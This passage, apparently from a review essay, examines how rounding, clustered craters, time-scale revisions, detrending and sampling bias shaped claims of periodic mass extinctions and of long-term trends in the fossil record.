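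The real ages were also rounder numbers than the simulated ones. Of the 13 craters at least 5 km across that otherwise met the criteria, 12 had ages in whole millions of years, and 6 of those ages ended in 0 or 5.

Rounding can make unrelated ages appear to follow a cycle. Suppose four unrelated craters are 13, 37, 72 and 98 Myr old. The best-fitting 30 Myr cycle has peaks at 10, 40, 70 and 100 Myr, so the craters miss the peaks by 2 or 3 Myr. If a geologist rounds the ages to the nearest 10 Myr, they match the peaks exactly. Random ages that can take any value will essentially never fit perfectly, so comparing the rounded ages with them makes the evidence for a cycle look overwhelming. A fair comparison rounds the random ages too. Each rounded age then falls on one of only three positions in the 30 Myr cycle, and the chance that the second, third and fourth ages all match the first is (1/3)³,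 or 1 in 27.

Jetsu (1997), in *The “human” statistics of terrestrial impact cratering rate*, searched several lists of craters for cycles between 2.2 and 200 Myr. The most significant cycles mostly had lengths that were whole numbers, such as 5 Myr, or simple fractions, such as 2.5 Myr. He called this effect of rounded ages the "human-signal". For example, the 13 craters from 1984 form 78 pairs, and in 13 of those pairs the ages differ by an exact multiple of 4 Myr, which would hardly ever happen with unrounded ages. Jetsu thought that rounding had "most probably" produced the 28.4 Myr cycle as well, perhaps as a multiple of 4 Myr.

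The evidence for that last step is weaker. Jetsu and Pelt (2000), in *Spurious periods in the terrestrial impact crater record*, concluded that rounding had distorted the original significance estimate. But Lyytinen and colleagues report that Jetsu and Pelt's test still found a 28.5 Myr cycle in the same data, with a p-value of 0.034 instead of the original 0.008. When Lyytinen and colleagues rounded their simulated ages, the number of false cycles between half and twice the true length changed little, although rounding could guarantee a false cycle outside that range. Rounding probably made the crater cycle look more convincing than it was, but may not have created it.

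The small sample was at least as serious a problem. Two of the 11 craters had the same listed age, leaving ten separate dates, and the age errors averaged 24% of the cycle. Lyytinen and colleagues calculated that even if every impact had been periodic, such a sample had only about a 3% chance of revealing the cycle at the 1% significance level. A detection was therefore only about three times as likely with a cycle as without one. If a third or more of the impacts were random, the chance fell to 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the discovery was not evidence of a cycle.

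### Better ages and clusters of craters

Geologists have since redated many of these craters. The table compares the ages that Alvarez and Muller used with those in Jetsu's 1997 data, which Lyytinen reprints. Each error is the crater's age minus the age of the nearest peak of the 28.4 Myr cycle, in millions of years.

| Crater | Age, 1984 | Error | Age, 1997 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ries | 14.8 | +1.8 | 15 | +2.0 |
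| Mistastin | 38 | −3.4 | 38 | −3.4 |
| Popigai | 39 | −2.4 | 35 | −6.4 |
| Lappajärvi | 77 | +7.2 | 77.3 | +7.5 |
| Steen River | 95 | −3.2 | 95 | −3.2 |
| Boltysh | 100 | +1.8 | 88 | −10.2 |
| Logoisk | 100 | +1.8 | 40 | −1.4 |
| Gosses Bluff | 130 | +3.4 | 142.5 | −12.5 |
| Rochechouart | 160 | +5.0 | 186 | +2.6 |
| Puchezh-Katunki | 183 | −0.4 | 175 | −8.4 |
| Manicouagan | 210 | −1.8 | 214 | +2.2 |

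The typical (root-mean-square) error nearly doubles, from 3.4 to 6.5 Myr. Ages unrelated to the cycle would give an error of about 8.2 Myr. Logoisk still fits only because its age changed by 60 Myr, close to two full cycles.

The stated age errors were also much too small. The 1984 list gave Boltysh's age as 100 ± 5 Myr, but by 2008 it had been revised to 65.17 ± 0.64 Myr, so the first figure was off by about seven times its stated error. Deutsch and Schärer pointed out in 1994 that such errors often cover only the precision of the laboratory measurement. A crater's rock can give a precise but wrong age, and a simulation that relies on the stated error will then overestimate the chance of finding a cycle.

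In 2006 Stothers reported another crater cycle, of 35 Myr, among large, well-dated craters. When Lyytinen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 such craters, they found a cycle of almost the same length, but random ages would produce one as strong 22% of the time. The age errors averaged only 6% of the cycle's length, so the test would almost certainly have detected a cycle if every impact had followed it. That makes the negative result much more informative than one from the 1984 craters would have been.

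*Periodic impact cratering and extinction events over the last 260 million years* (Rampino and Caldeira, 2015) found a cycle of 25.8 Myr in the ages of 37 craters, close to the 27 Myr cycle it found in eight extinctions. *A tale of clusters* (Meier and Holm-Alwmark, 2017) repeated the crater analysis with new, more precise ages for some impacts, and the cycle became much weaker. It found no significant cycle in the last 500 Myr when it used only craters with accurate and precise ages.

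They traced the difference to groups of craters with overlapping ages. Such clusters can form when an asteroid breaks up and several pieces hit the Earth within a short time. The Rayleigh test, a common test for cycles, shows why these clusters matter. It multiplies the number of craters, n, by the square of R, the length of the average arrow in the clock example, to give z = nR². For any one cycle length, random ages give a value of z or more with a probability of about e^(−z).

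Suppose four unrelated impacts give R = 0.8. Then z is 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, and the p-value is about 0.08. If each impact were instead three impacts of the same age, R would still be 0.8, but n would be 12 and z would be 7.68, so the p-value would fall to about 0.0005. The test would be counting each of the four independent events three times.

Meier and Holm-Alwmark found that the 26 Myr cycle in the clustered craters was highly significant when compared with random individual ages, but not when compared with randomly spaced clusters. They concluded that there is currently no evidence of periodicity in the crater record. The simulations of mixed records show that it could still contain an undetected minority of periodic impacts, but the craters no longer independently support an extinction cycle.

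### A rhythm in the length of the stages

The geological time scale is another source of systematic error in extinction dates. Stigler and Wagner argued in 1987 that its stages could themselves produce a cycle of around 26 Myr. Lieberman and Melott's *Considering the Case for Biodiversity Cycles* (2007) used the 2004 time scale and found that the lengths of the stages and their subdivisions rose and fell with a period of 27.5 Myr (p = 0.001).

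That rhythm in stage lengths can make steady extinction look like a cycle. If about 2% of genera die out every million years, a 4 Myr stage loses about 8% of them and a 9 Myr stage about 18%. If long stages recur every 27 Myr, so will peaks in the extinction percentage. Lieberman and Melott found a 27 Myr cycle in extinction percentages, with a p-value of 0.02. When they divided by the length of each interval, no cycle in extinctions or in the appearance of new genera was significant even at the 10% level.

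This correction can also hide a real cycle. If a sudden catastrophe kills 20% of genera, the loss is 20% however long the stage lasts. Dividing by the stage's length gives 5% per million years for a 4-million-year stage but 2.2% for a 9-million-year stage, so two equally severe catastrophes appear to differ in severity. The right method depends on whether extinctions happen steadily or in bursts, which palaeontologists still disagreed about.

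Lieberman and Melott therefore tried a method that does not depend on interval length. They kept running totals of extinctions and of new genera, subtracted the long-term trend from each and looked for cycles in what remained. They found a 27 Myr cycle in new genera (p = 0.01), but the significant cycle in extinctions was now 62 Myr. They took the 27 Myr result as a hint that the rhythm in the stages might reflect something real in the history of life. This only weakly supports Raup and Sepkoski, whose claim was about extinctions, and Lieberman and Melott themselves found the switch puzzling.

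The rhythm in the stages largely disappeared when Melott and Bambach used the 2012 time scale. The 27 Myr peak in the lengths of Sepkoski's intervals was much smaller than before and lower than the peaks around it, and the intervals of the Paleobiology Database, a separate compilation of fossils, had no such peak. This removes one explanation for the extinction cycle, which Melott and Bambach still found on the new scale. The rhythm in the stages had a p-value of 0.001, but this was calculated as if the dates were correct, and the rhythm largely vanished within a few years because geologists revised them.

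A pattern can survive a revision of the time scale. The 2004 scale lengthened roughly the last 250 Myr by about 3%. Melott and Bambach say the estimated length of the extinction cycle rose from 26 to 27 Myr because of this change and new dates for older rocks. Stretching all the dates evenly changes a cycle's length but not its regularity, while moving some boundaries more than others can create or remove regularity.

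Before trusting a pattern in uncertain data, researchers should add that pattern to artificial data with realistic errors and measure how often their test detects it. Their null model should also have the same rounding, clusters and uneven intervals as the real data.

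## How much did the choice of data and method shape the result?

Even if every date were exact, a list of extinctions would depend on how taxonomists had defined families and on which rocks had survived. Analysts then make further choices, such as which entries to drop and which long-term trend to subtract. Any of these can create or hide a pattern.

### Families that only seem to die out

Birds descend from dinosaurs, but traditional classifications put them in a separate group. These classifications therefore treat dinosaurs as having died out 66 million years ago, although one branch is still alive. Biologists call a group paraphyletic if it leaves out some descendants of its common ancestor, and monophyletic if it includes them all. When the last members of a paraphyletic group evolve into something with another name, a fossil database records a pseudoextinction, meaning an extinction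 in the data even though no lineage has ended.

The palaeontologists Colin Patterson and Andrew Smith thought that such errors might explain the 26 Myr cycle, and Sepkoski answered them in a short exchange in *Nature*, *Is the Periodicity of Extinctions a Taxonomic Artefact?* (Patterson, Smith and Sepkoski, 1987). Patterson and Smith checked the fish and the echinoderms (sea urchins, starfish and their relatives), which made up about 20% of the family data, in a fuller study, *Periodicity in Extinction* (1989). They found that only 25% of these extinctions were of monophyletic groups with the correct stage, and they called the other 75% noise. Bailer-Jones attributes all of this noise to taxonomic definitions, but it also included spurious data from other sources.

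The checked families showed five of the eight extinction peaks that Raup and Sepkoski had kept in 1986, but all five came from the noise and not from the sound extinctions. This is weaker evidence against the peaks than it seems. The checked families were a fifth of the 567 in the 1984 study, or about 113, and only a quarter of those were sound extinctions. That leaves about 28, fewer than one for each of the 39 stages, which could hardly show a peak even if the peaks were real.

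It is harder to explain why the errors peaked at those times. One possible reason is that some stages have unusually rich fossil beds. If collectors know a family from only one such bed, its last appearance falls there no matter when it died out. Patterson and Smith thought that 16% of the family extinctions reflected such peaks of fossilization. In a random sample of genera the share was 32%, and only 31% of the genus extinctions were plausible, compared with 47% for families. By these figures, the genus data were worse than the family data, although Raup and Sepkoski had turned to genera for better data.

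Sepkoski and Kendrick (1993) later tested the objection about classification in *Numerical experiments with model monophyletic and paraphyletic taxa*. They simulated evolutionary trees, divided them into groups and compared the groups with the underlying species. Both monophyletic and paraphyletic groups recovered the basic pattern of diversity. Paraphyletic groups did so more reliably when fossils were scarce, though they tended to make mass extinctions look smaller. These results are good evidence against the claim that paraphyletic groups are useless. But Sepkoski and Kendrick chose the paraphyletic groups at random, whereas real taxonomists may be more likely to change a name at a well-known boundary between stages. Pseudoextinctions would then cluster at those boundaries. The simulation also doesn't address the errors in the dates.

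Researchers must also decide how large a peak has to be to count as a mass extinction. According to Bailer-Jones, Richard Bambach's 2006 review, *Phanerozoic Biodiversity Mass Extinctions*, found only three events in Sepkoski's genus data with extinction significantly above the background level. Yet the same review lists 18 intervals that fit Sepkoski's definition of a mass extinction and stand out however one tabulates the data. Three events are too few to test for a cycle, but 18 might be enough. Marshall reports that in a newer database even the five largest extinctions are consistent with a single continuous distribution of extinction rates, so there is no obvious cutoff.

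### Missing rock

The amount of surviving rock also affects when groups seem to disappear. Suppose that 100 genera live in stage A, 10% of genera die out at the end of each stage, and no new ones appear. Ten die out at the end of A and nine at the end of B. If little rock survives from stage B, collectors may find only three of those nine there, and the other six will have their last known fossils in A. If all the survivors turn up in stage C, the apparent extinction rate is 16% in A (16 of 100 genera) and about 4% in B (3 of 84), although the true rate was 10% in both.

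Peters and Foote argued in 2002 that changes in the amount of exposed rock could explain much of the variation in the marine fossil record, even if the extinction rate stayed the same. But changes in the amount of rock and extinctions may share a cause. When the sea level falls, shallow seas shrink, which can kill marine animals and also leave less marine rock. Correcting for the amount of rock would then remove real extinctions along with false ones. *Disentangling rock record bias and common-cause from redundancy*, a study of British fossils, therefore advises against using rock area as a simple correction unless a common cause can be ruled out.

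### A 62-million-year cycle in diversity

A later claim shows how much can depend on the analysis. In 2005 Robert Rohde and Richard Muller, a physicist who had helped propose that the Sun has an unseen companion, reported a 62-million-year cycle in the number of marine genera alive at one time. They used Sepkoski's last compendium, with 36,380 genera, and the 2004 time scale. They then removed more than half of the genera, those with poor dates or only a single occurrence, which left 17,797.

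Diversity has risen a great deal over the last 540 Myr, so Rohde and Muller fitted a cubic curve (one with up to two bends) and subtracted it, a step called detrending. The strongest wave in the remainder had a period of 62 ± 3 Myr and accounted for 35% of the remaining variance. A weaker wave had a period of about 140 Myr.

They compared both waves with two null models, running 30,000 simulations of each. One treated diversity as a random walk, putting the real rises and falls in random order, adding them up and subtracting a new cubic from the result. The other cut the detrended record into 20 blocks of about 27 Myr each and shuffled them, which kept the correlations within each block.

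| Cycle | Null model | Chance of a peak this strong at this period | Chance at any period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 Myr | Random walk | below 0.00005 | below 0.0013 |
| 62 Myr | Shuffled blocks | 0.00036 | 0.010 |
| 140 Myr | Random walk | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 140 Myr | Shuffled blocks | 0.0056 | 0.13 |

As with the 26 Myr cycle, Bailer-Jones relies on the probability that chance would produce so strong a cycle at any period. By that measure, the 62 Myr cycle is still significant and the 140 Myr cycle is not. The authors used two null models, both better than the simple shuffles of 1984, and reported the results of each. They also reported that the significance of the 62 Myr cycle would have been questionable with older versions of the geologic time scale.

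### What happens without detrending

Omerbashich (2006), in *A Gauss-Vaníček Spectral Analysis of the Sepkoski Compendium*, objected to how Rohde and Muller prepared the data. Their version of Fourier analysis needs evenly spaced values, so they filled the gaps by repeating values, turning 167 data points into about 2,170. They also added zeros to lengthen the series. Omerbashich instead fitted waves directly to the unevenly spaced data, without subtracting a trend. He found significant cycles of 194 and 140 Myr but none of 62 Myr, and concluded that the data processing had produced the reported cycle.

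Omerbashich had changed several things at once. In 2007 James Cornette separated their effects by applying Omerbashich's method to the 167 points after subtracting the cubic trend, and he found the 62 Myr cycle again. Without subtracting the trend, he found no significant cycle with either method. The filled gaps and added zeros therefore made little difference, and the results had differed mainly because Omerbashich did not subtract the trend. Omerbashich replied that only raw data could provide an independent check.

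Lieberman and Melott report that the cubic trend accounts for 95% of the variation in diversity. The 62 Myr wave accounts for 35% of the remaining 5%, or less than 2% of the total. In the raw data, the long rise hides a wave that small. Subtracting the trend is a reasonable way to look for the wave, as long as the two have separate causes, but the wave is still a minor part of the history of diversity.

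Detrending can create slow waves too. The residual from a best-fitting cubic must cross zero at least four times. If it crossed only three times, adding a small cubic with the same signs would improve the fit, so the original cubic would not have been the best. Four crossings divide a 515 Myr record into five stretches averaging about 100 Myr, alternately above and below the curve. Even a random walk will therefore show slow swings of roughly 200 Myr or less after detrending. This is a good reason to distrust the 140 Myr cycle.

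The 62 Myr cycle is less vulnerable to this. Rohde and Muller detrended their simulated random walks in the same way, so their p-value already accounts for the effect of detrending. When Lieberman and Melott replaced the cubic with an exponential curve, the p-value rose only from 0.01 to about 0.02. The cycle also survived when they removed any one of three major mass extinctions.

Lieberman and Melott found a strong 61-Myr cycle in the fossil record between 519 and 150 Myr ago (p = 0.001) but none in the last 150 Myr. They found this troubling because many palaeontologists think the younger fossils are better, and it is hard to imagine a geological or astronomical cause that stops two-thirds of the way through the record. However, 150 Myr covers fewer than two and a half cycles, so it is not a very strong test.

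The absence of the 62 Myr cycle from the more recent record also weakens one of the objections. In 2005 Andrew Smith and Alistair McGowan reported that the diversity of short-lived genera, after detrending, rose and fell with the area of exposed sedimentary rock. They suggested that the cycle might therefore come from uneven sampling. Long-lived genera, which missing rock affects less, showed no cycle, although they may also be better at surviving a real crisis. But Smith and McGowan's comparison ran from the Late Triassic to the middle Eocene, and Lieberman and Melott found no significant 62 Myr cycle in almost all of that interval. Rock area may explain the changes in diversity that Smith and McGowan studied, but those changes did not produce the cycle.

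### A second database

Researchers could check the result against the Paleobiology Database, which records individual fossil collections and so lets them correct for uneven sampling. In 2008 John Alroy found no significant autocorrelation in its data and no cycle near 26 Myr. Melott (2008), in *Long-Term Cycles in the History of Life*, used Alroy's data and found a cycle of 63 Myr with a p-value of 0.001.

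Melott argued that Alroy had missed the autocorrelation by stopping at lags of about 110 Myr, because the data showed a clear swing of about 150 Myr over longer lags. But a 63 Myr cycle should already show up within 110 Myr, and Melott himself suspected that subtracting the cubic had created the longer swing, since the swing lost its significance when he subtracted a straight line instead. His better argument is that the 62 Myr cycle remained significant after he subtracted the straight line. He also pointed out that Alroy's analysis contained peaks near both periods, which Alroy had dismissed as coincidence.

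Melott then compared the timing of the cycles in the two databases. The peaks of the 62 Myr cycle differed by 1.6 Myr, whereas those of the longer cycle differed by 33 Myr. If the timing in the two databases were unrelated, the peaks of the 62 Myr cycle would match within 1.6 Myr in either direction about 5% of the time (3.2 divided by 62).

However, both databases describe the same history. If diversity happened to rise and fall a few times at roughly even intervals, two accurate records would show the same timing, whether or not there was a cycle. The match is therefore good evidence that the fluctuations are not just a quirk of Sepkoski's compilation, but much weaker evidence that they are periodic.

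### When agreement is not independent

Many studies have reported extinction or impact cycles of 25 to 33 Myr, which can look like strong confirmation. Bailer-Jones points out that many of them used the same fossils, time scales and methods, and that others found different cycles or none. Ten studies that share most of their errors may be worth little more than one. If their errors all have the same size and a correlation of r with each other, n studies are worth as much as

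n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent studies. For ten studies and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2.

Knowing the expected answer can also influence which results people keep. Bailer-Jones gives an example from astronomy, where published distances to a nearby galaxy, the Large Magellanic Cloud, agree more closely than they should, given their stated errors. Researchers who get an unusual answer may look harder for mistakes or not publish it.

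A known period can guide a search even when the researchers are honest. Ding and colleagues (2006), in *Insights into the Coupling of Duplication Events and Macroevolution*, searched the estimated ages of duplicated animal genes for cycles already reported from fossils. They subtracted a cubic trend, used versions of Rohde and Muller's two null models and counted a cycle if it passed under either one. A 61 Myr cycle had a p-value of 0.0098 under one model and 0.14 under the other, so it would have failed if they had required it to pass under both. The gene data were new, but the choice of trend, null models and target all came from the fossil study.

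### Cycles in layered rocks

Geologists have had a similar argument over how often researchers find cycles in layered sediments where none exist. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit alter the climate over tens to hundreds of thousands of years and can leave regular layers in the rock. Unlike the extinction cycle, these orbital cycles have a known cause, and hardly anyone doubts that some rocks record them.

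In 2011 Vaughan, Bailey and David Smith argued that the vast majority of cycles reported from measurements along a column of rock were almost certainly false. They blamed an unsuitable model of the background noise and the failure to correct for searching many periods. Smith illustrates the second problem in *Misplaced confidence* (2020) with a random series of 1,024 values, which gives 512 frequencies to test. About 26 of them should pass a 95% threshold by chance. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of 99.99% for each frequency, and at that level the random series had no significant cycles.

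Correcting for the number of frequencies is not enough if researchers also adjust the analysis as they go. They can choose how to clean the data, which noise model to use and which combination of orbital cycles to look for. *The Garden of Forking Paths* puts the field's success rate in finding cycles at nearly 100% and suggests confirmation bias as a reason, since researchers do not treat the absence of cycles as a possible result. *The Orbital Cycle Factory* (2023) examined sixty recent analyses and found that many of the reported cycles depended on the invalid test.

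Researchers have still more freedom because they don't know how fast the sediment built up. Layers 1 metre apart represent 20,000 years if the sediment grew by 5 cm every thousand years, but 100,000 years if it grew by 1 cm, and either interval could match an orbital cycle.

Linda Hinnov and colleagues, who study these cycles, consider the corrections too extreme and treat the thresholds as informal guides. They argue that such strict tests are inappropriate because random changes in the rate of sedimentation distort real cycles. Kemp, in *Optimizing significance testing of astronomical forcing in cyclostratigraphy*, is concerned with the balance between false alarms and missed cycles, since a stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cycles. This is a fair concern, but searching 512 frequencies with a 95% threshold still carries much more than a 5% chance of a false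 alarm.

The most convincing reply came from a researcher who accepted the criticisms and retested his own work. Weedon (2020), in *Confirmed detection of Palaeogene and Jurassic orbitally-forced sedimentary cycles*, used a more flexible noise model and controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported cycles that are false. All seven rock formations he studied had at least one section with a cycle that passed at a 5% rate, and four formations had cycles that passed at 0.01%.

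Weedon admits that choosing which sections to analyse is another form of searching and he does not know how to correct for it. But in three cases he used the complete data and still found cycles at the 0.01% level. His results show that a faulty test can detect a real cycle, but not how many published cycles are real, because he chose formations from his own earlier studies rather than a random sample of the literature.

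Ruhl, Hesselbo and colleagues matched several cycles in the calcium content of a rock core from Wales to changes in the Earth's orbit. Smith reports that after correction, a cycle of about 1 metre was still significant, one of about half a metre was only marginally significant, and the others were not significant. The core is evidence for both sides, since it seems to contain cycles, but fewer than the original study reported.

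Anyone who claims a pattern should therefore show that it still appears under other reasonable definitions, data selections and trends, and report how many alternatives they tried. Further studies count as independent support only to the extent that they use different data and could have reported finding no pattern.

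## Which long-term trends in the fossil record held up, and which did not?

Before looking for cycles in diversity, Rohde and Muller subtracted a long rise that accounts for about 95% of the variation. Palaeontologists have reported that rise as a trend, and have also claimed that animals have grown larger and that lineages change steadily in one direction. Testing these claims requires a different null model from testing for cycles, because a series with no tendency to rise can still climb for a very long time by chance.

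### How a random walk produces a trend

If you toss a coin repeatedly, adding a point for heads and subtracting one for tails, the score is a random walk, meaning that each value is the previous one plus a random step. Nothing pulls the score back towards zero, so after n tosses it is typically about √n points away, which is 10 points after 100 tosses and 100 after 10,000. About 40% of long walks spend at least 90% of their length on the same side of zero. Anyone who saw only a chart of such a walk would probably look for a cause.

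In 1973 Raup, Stephen Jay Gould, Thomas Schopf and Daniel Simberloff simulated evolutionary trees in which lineages split or died out at random. The simulated trees looked much like real ones. Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, quotes their conclusion that "a high degree of apparent order can arise in purely stochastic systems". Evolution could still have causes in their model, which allowed for natural selection in every generation but had its direction change at random over longer periods.

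Four years later, in *The shape of evolution*, Gould, Raup and colleagues compared simulated groups with fossil ones and called the similarity their outstanding result. One difference was that groups still alive today are much larger than extinct ones. A random model could produce this size gap too, even if the survivors were no better designed. Suppose that at each step a lineage has a 10% chance of splitting, a 10% chance of dying out and an 80% chance of carrying on. The average number of lineages per starting lineage stays at one. After 50 steps, though, only about one group in six still exists, and the survivors average about six lineages each. Someone who studied only the survivors would see sixfold growth and could mistake it for a general tendency to grow.

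Stanley and colleagues objected in 1981 that such simulations used unrealistic probabilities and group sizes. This is a fair criticism of how well the simulations match real groups, but it does not justify reporting a trend without checking what chance alone would produce.

Bookstein's *Random walk and the existence of evolutionary rates* (1987) offered a way to test whether a trend differs from a random walk. The test takes the furthest distance that a series of n steps ever gets from its starting point and divides it by σ√n, where σ is the typical size of one step. For a random walk, this ratio exceeds 2.5 about 2.5% of the time and falls below 0.56 about as often. A ratio above 2.5 suggests a real direction, and one below 0.56 suggests that something is holding the trait in place. Bookstein reanalysed measurements of *Globorotalia tumida*, a single-celled sea creature that other researchers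 had used as an example of evolution in a sudden burst, and found them consistent with a random walk whose speed varied.

He also argued that researchers cannot speak of a rate of evolution until they have rejected a random walk as the explanation, because a random walk's apparent speed falls the longer one watches it. A random walk typically moves 10σ in 100 steps, or 0.1σ per step, but only 100σ in 10,000 steps, or 0.01σ per step.

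Bookstein acknowledged that the test has low power. If a trait rises by an average of 0.1σ per step, the test will detect the trend about 10% of the time over 100 steps and about 80% of the time over 1,000. Many fossil series are much shorter than that.

### Has life become more diverse?

Sepkoski's counts of marine families and genera rise strongly over the last 250 Myr. In 1986 Hoffman and Fenster, in *Randomness and Diversification in the Phanerozoic*, reproduced the main features of the marine curve with 75 random groups. They scattered 60 of them over 50 time steps, added the other 15 in an early burst and removed ten groups at step 33 to represent the end-Permian extinction. However, new groups kept arriving throughout, so the simulation was bound to show a long-term rise, and Hoffman and Fenster had put in the two largest events by hand. They said that a good fit did not prove their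 model, but the fit does suggest that the smaller ups and downs need no special explanation.

Raup had raised a more basic doubt in 1972, arguing that much of the rise might come from uneven sampling. Younger fossils are often better preserved and easier to dig up, a bias that Newman and Palmer's *Models of Extinction* calls the "pull of the recent". Living animals add to this bias because biologists know them far better than extinct ones. If a living genus has one known fossil, 30 Myr old, compilers count it as present throughout the last 30 Myr, but they count an extinct genus with one known fossil in only a single stage.

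One remedy is to compare samples of equal size. Suppose palaeontologists have 1,000 fossils from a recent period, ten from each of 100 genera, and only 100 fossils from an older period, which belong to 50 genera. If they draw 100 of the recent fossils at random, they will find about 65 genera, so most of the apparent doubling disappears. In 2008 Alroy and colleagues applied similar corrections to the Paleobiology Database, and the steep rise in marine diversity since the Cretaceous shrank to a modest one.

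Samples of equal size are still not comparable if they come from different amounts of the globe. A hundred fossils from two continents will usually include more genera than a hundred from one, because each continent has some animals of its own. Vilhena and Smith (2013), in *Spatial Bias in the Marine Fossil Record*, examined 481,613 marine fossils and found that where the sites were and how intensively people had collected almost completely determined where diversity appeared to be high.

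The reported exponential rise in the diversity of land vertebrates did not hold up. *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates is an artefact* (2020) found that the rise came from growth in the area where people had found fossils. Changes in that area explained between one third and two thirds of the changes in the "global" diversity curve. Changes in the amount of habitable land did not account for the match between fossil area and diversity.

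An earlier study, *Controlling for the species-area effect supports constrained long-term Mesozoic terrestrial vertebrate diversification* (2017), compared regions of equal size. It found that the diversity of non-flying land vertebrates was essentially flat for most of the age of the dinosaurs. Within about ten million years of the end-Cretaceous extinction, diversity had risen to three to four times its previous level. The increase was real, but it came as a step, which a smooth curve through the whole record would have missed.

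The evidence for the sea is less clear. In *Unravelling the drivers of marine biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* (2025), a simulation based on past climates shows diversity levelling off at the end of the Cretaceous, while the fossil count keeps rising. The gap may come from poorer sampling of older rocks or from faults in the simulation, so the comparison cannot show whether diversity really kept rising. *Global patterns are key to understanding macroevolution* (2026) argues that researchers should not give up on global curves, because estimates for single regions are potentially even more sensitive to bias.

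The claim of an exponential rise in diversity on land therefore did not hold up, at least as a description of global diversity. The claim of a rise in the sea has held up in a weaker form. In July 2026, *Marine biodiversity was greater in the presence of ecosystem engineers* still said only that marine diversity "appears to have been increasing", and it listed the sampling objections.

### Have animals become larger?

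Cope's rule holds that lineages tend to evolve towards larger bodies. But average size can increase without any such tendency if the first members of a group are near the minimum size for an animal, because their descendants can evolve to be much larger but only slightly smaller.

UC Santa Cruz's *Evolutionary trends exercise* has students simulate a bounded random walk by tossing coins. If a score of zero must go up to 1, the average score after 100 tosses is about 8, even though every other score is equally likely to rise or fall. Without the limit, the average would be zero.

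In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea called a trend passive if lineages are pushed in different directions and driven if most are pushed the same way. He proposed several ways to tell them apart. The simplest is to look at the smallest species. In a driven trend, the minimum size should rise along with the average and the maximum, whereas in a passive trend it stays near the lower limit on size. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that this works only if the ancestor is well away from the limit, because the descendants of a very small ancestor will probably be larger in either kind of trend.

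Whether a trend is driven or passive can also depend on scale. If half the groups in a record are driven towards larger size and half towards smaller size, the trend is driven within each group but passive overall.

In *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), Heim and colleagues tested the rule on 17,208 genera of marine animals from the last 542 million years. Average body volume increased 150-fold, which is roughly a fivefold increase in length for an animal of the same shape. The maximum increased more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten. By McShea's simplest test, this looks like a passive trend. But Heim and colleagues also found that neutral drift, in which size changes at random from a small starting value, could not explain the increase.

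They attributed the trend to classes of larger animals having produced more genera. Suppose the typical volume stays at 1 millilitre in one class and 1 litre in another. If the larger class goes from 10% of all genera to 50%, the average volume, calculated on a logarithmic scale, increases about 16-fold even though no lineage has grown. The study therefore supports a trend towards larger size in marine animals as a whole, but not a general pressure on every population to become larger.

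*Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* (2020) objects that the data could not include many animals tiny enough to live between grains of sand. If such animals became more varied over time but left few fossils, the minimum size may have fallen further, and the average size risen less, than the data suggest. The objection matters less for the huge increase in maximum size.

Outside the sea, the evidence for Cope's rule is mixed. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* (2023) found no directional trend in turtles and concluded that such trends are rare among vertebrates, with mammals and pterosaurs as exceptions. *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs* (2021) found that a directional model explained the sizes of crocodiles and their extinct relatives no better than a random walk. Other studies have found support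 for the rule in groups including dinosaurs and Palaeozoic brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals. *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* (2024) mentions the suggestion that the rule is partly a product of selective perception. Cope's rule describes some groups, and marine animals taken together, but it does not hold as a general law.

### Do lineages change steadily in one direction?

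Palaeontologists had long disagreed about whether species change gradually or stay much the same between short bursts of change, and some drew opposite conclusions from the same fossils. In *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, Hunt (2007) replaced verbal descriptions with statistical models. He collected 251 series of measurements from 53 lineages, including plankton, molluscs and mammals, and asked which of three models best explained each series.

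| Model | What it assumes | Share of series it explained best |
|---|---|---|
| Directional change | Steps are larger or more frequent in one direction, so the average step is not zero | 5% |
| Random walk | The average step is zero | 49% |
| Stasis | The trait varies around a fixed value | 46% |

Hunt did not treat the random walk as a null model that the others had to overturn. He scored all three with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes adjustable parameters:

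AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

Here K is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. The model with the lowest score is preferred. The directional model has one more parameter than the random walk, so to score lower it must make the data more than e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the random walk does. Hunt used a version that penalizes extra parameters more heavily when a series is short, and some of his series had only six samples.

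The data from some famous cases fit more than one pattern of change. Cisne and colleagues described a sudden change in the number of body rings in the trilobite *Flexicalymene*, but another author cited the same data as an example of gradual change. In *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, Hunt gives the sudden change 51% of the statistical support, a random walk 38% and steady directional change 12%. The data count against stasis but are not enough to choose between a sudden change and a random walk.

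A low share for directional change does not mean that natural selection was rare. The best evidence comes from about 5,000 fossil stickleback fish in a lake bed with countable yearly layers. Independent evidence indicated that selection had reduced their armour, yet numerous tests found no directional change. Hunt and colleagues then tried a model in which the armour evolves towards a new optimum and changes more slowly as it gets closer. This model fit the data conclusively better than a random walk. The earlier tests had looked for steady change, which adaptation to a new environment does not usually produce. If the samples had been further apart in time, the whole episode would have looked like a jump.

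Weak selection can also be hard to detect in noisy data. If the average step is 0.1σ upwards, a single step goes up only 54% of the time, but after 400 steps the trait will be above its starting point about 98% of the time. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) makes the general point that a weak, persistent pressure looks like noise at a fine scale and like a trend at a coarse one.

Measurement error makes trends harder to judge. In Hunt's data, sampling error accounted for, on average, 44% of the variation in form. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that with realistic errors it is extremely difficult to estimate how much the steps in a random walk vary. The estimate often comes out negative, which is impossible, so researchers have to set it to zero. As a result, the model can overestimate or underestimate directional change.

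Even so, the old view that lineages change steadily in one direction has not held up. A later review, *Approaches to Macroevolution*, also ranks sustained directional change as the least frequent pattern. Hunt acknowledged that directional change may be more common than it looks but too brief to show up in most fossil series.

### When two trends agree

Two series that both drift over time can seem closely related even if neither affects the other. Rampino and Stothers compared nine extinction dates with the Sun's crossings of the galactic plane, but those dates correlate almost as strongly with the first nine prime numbers.

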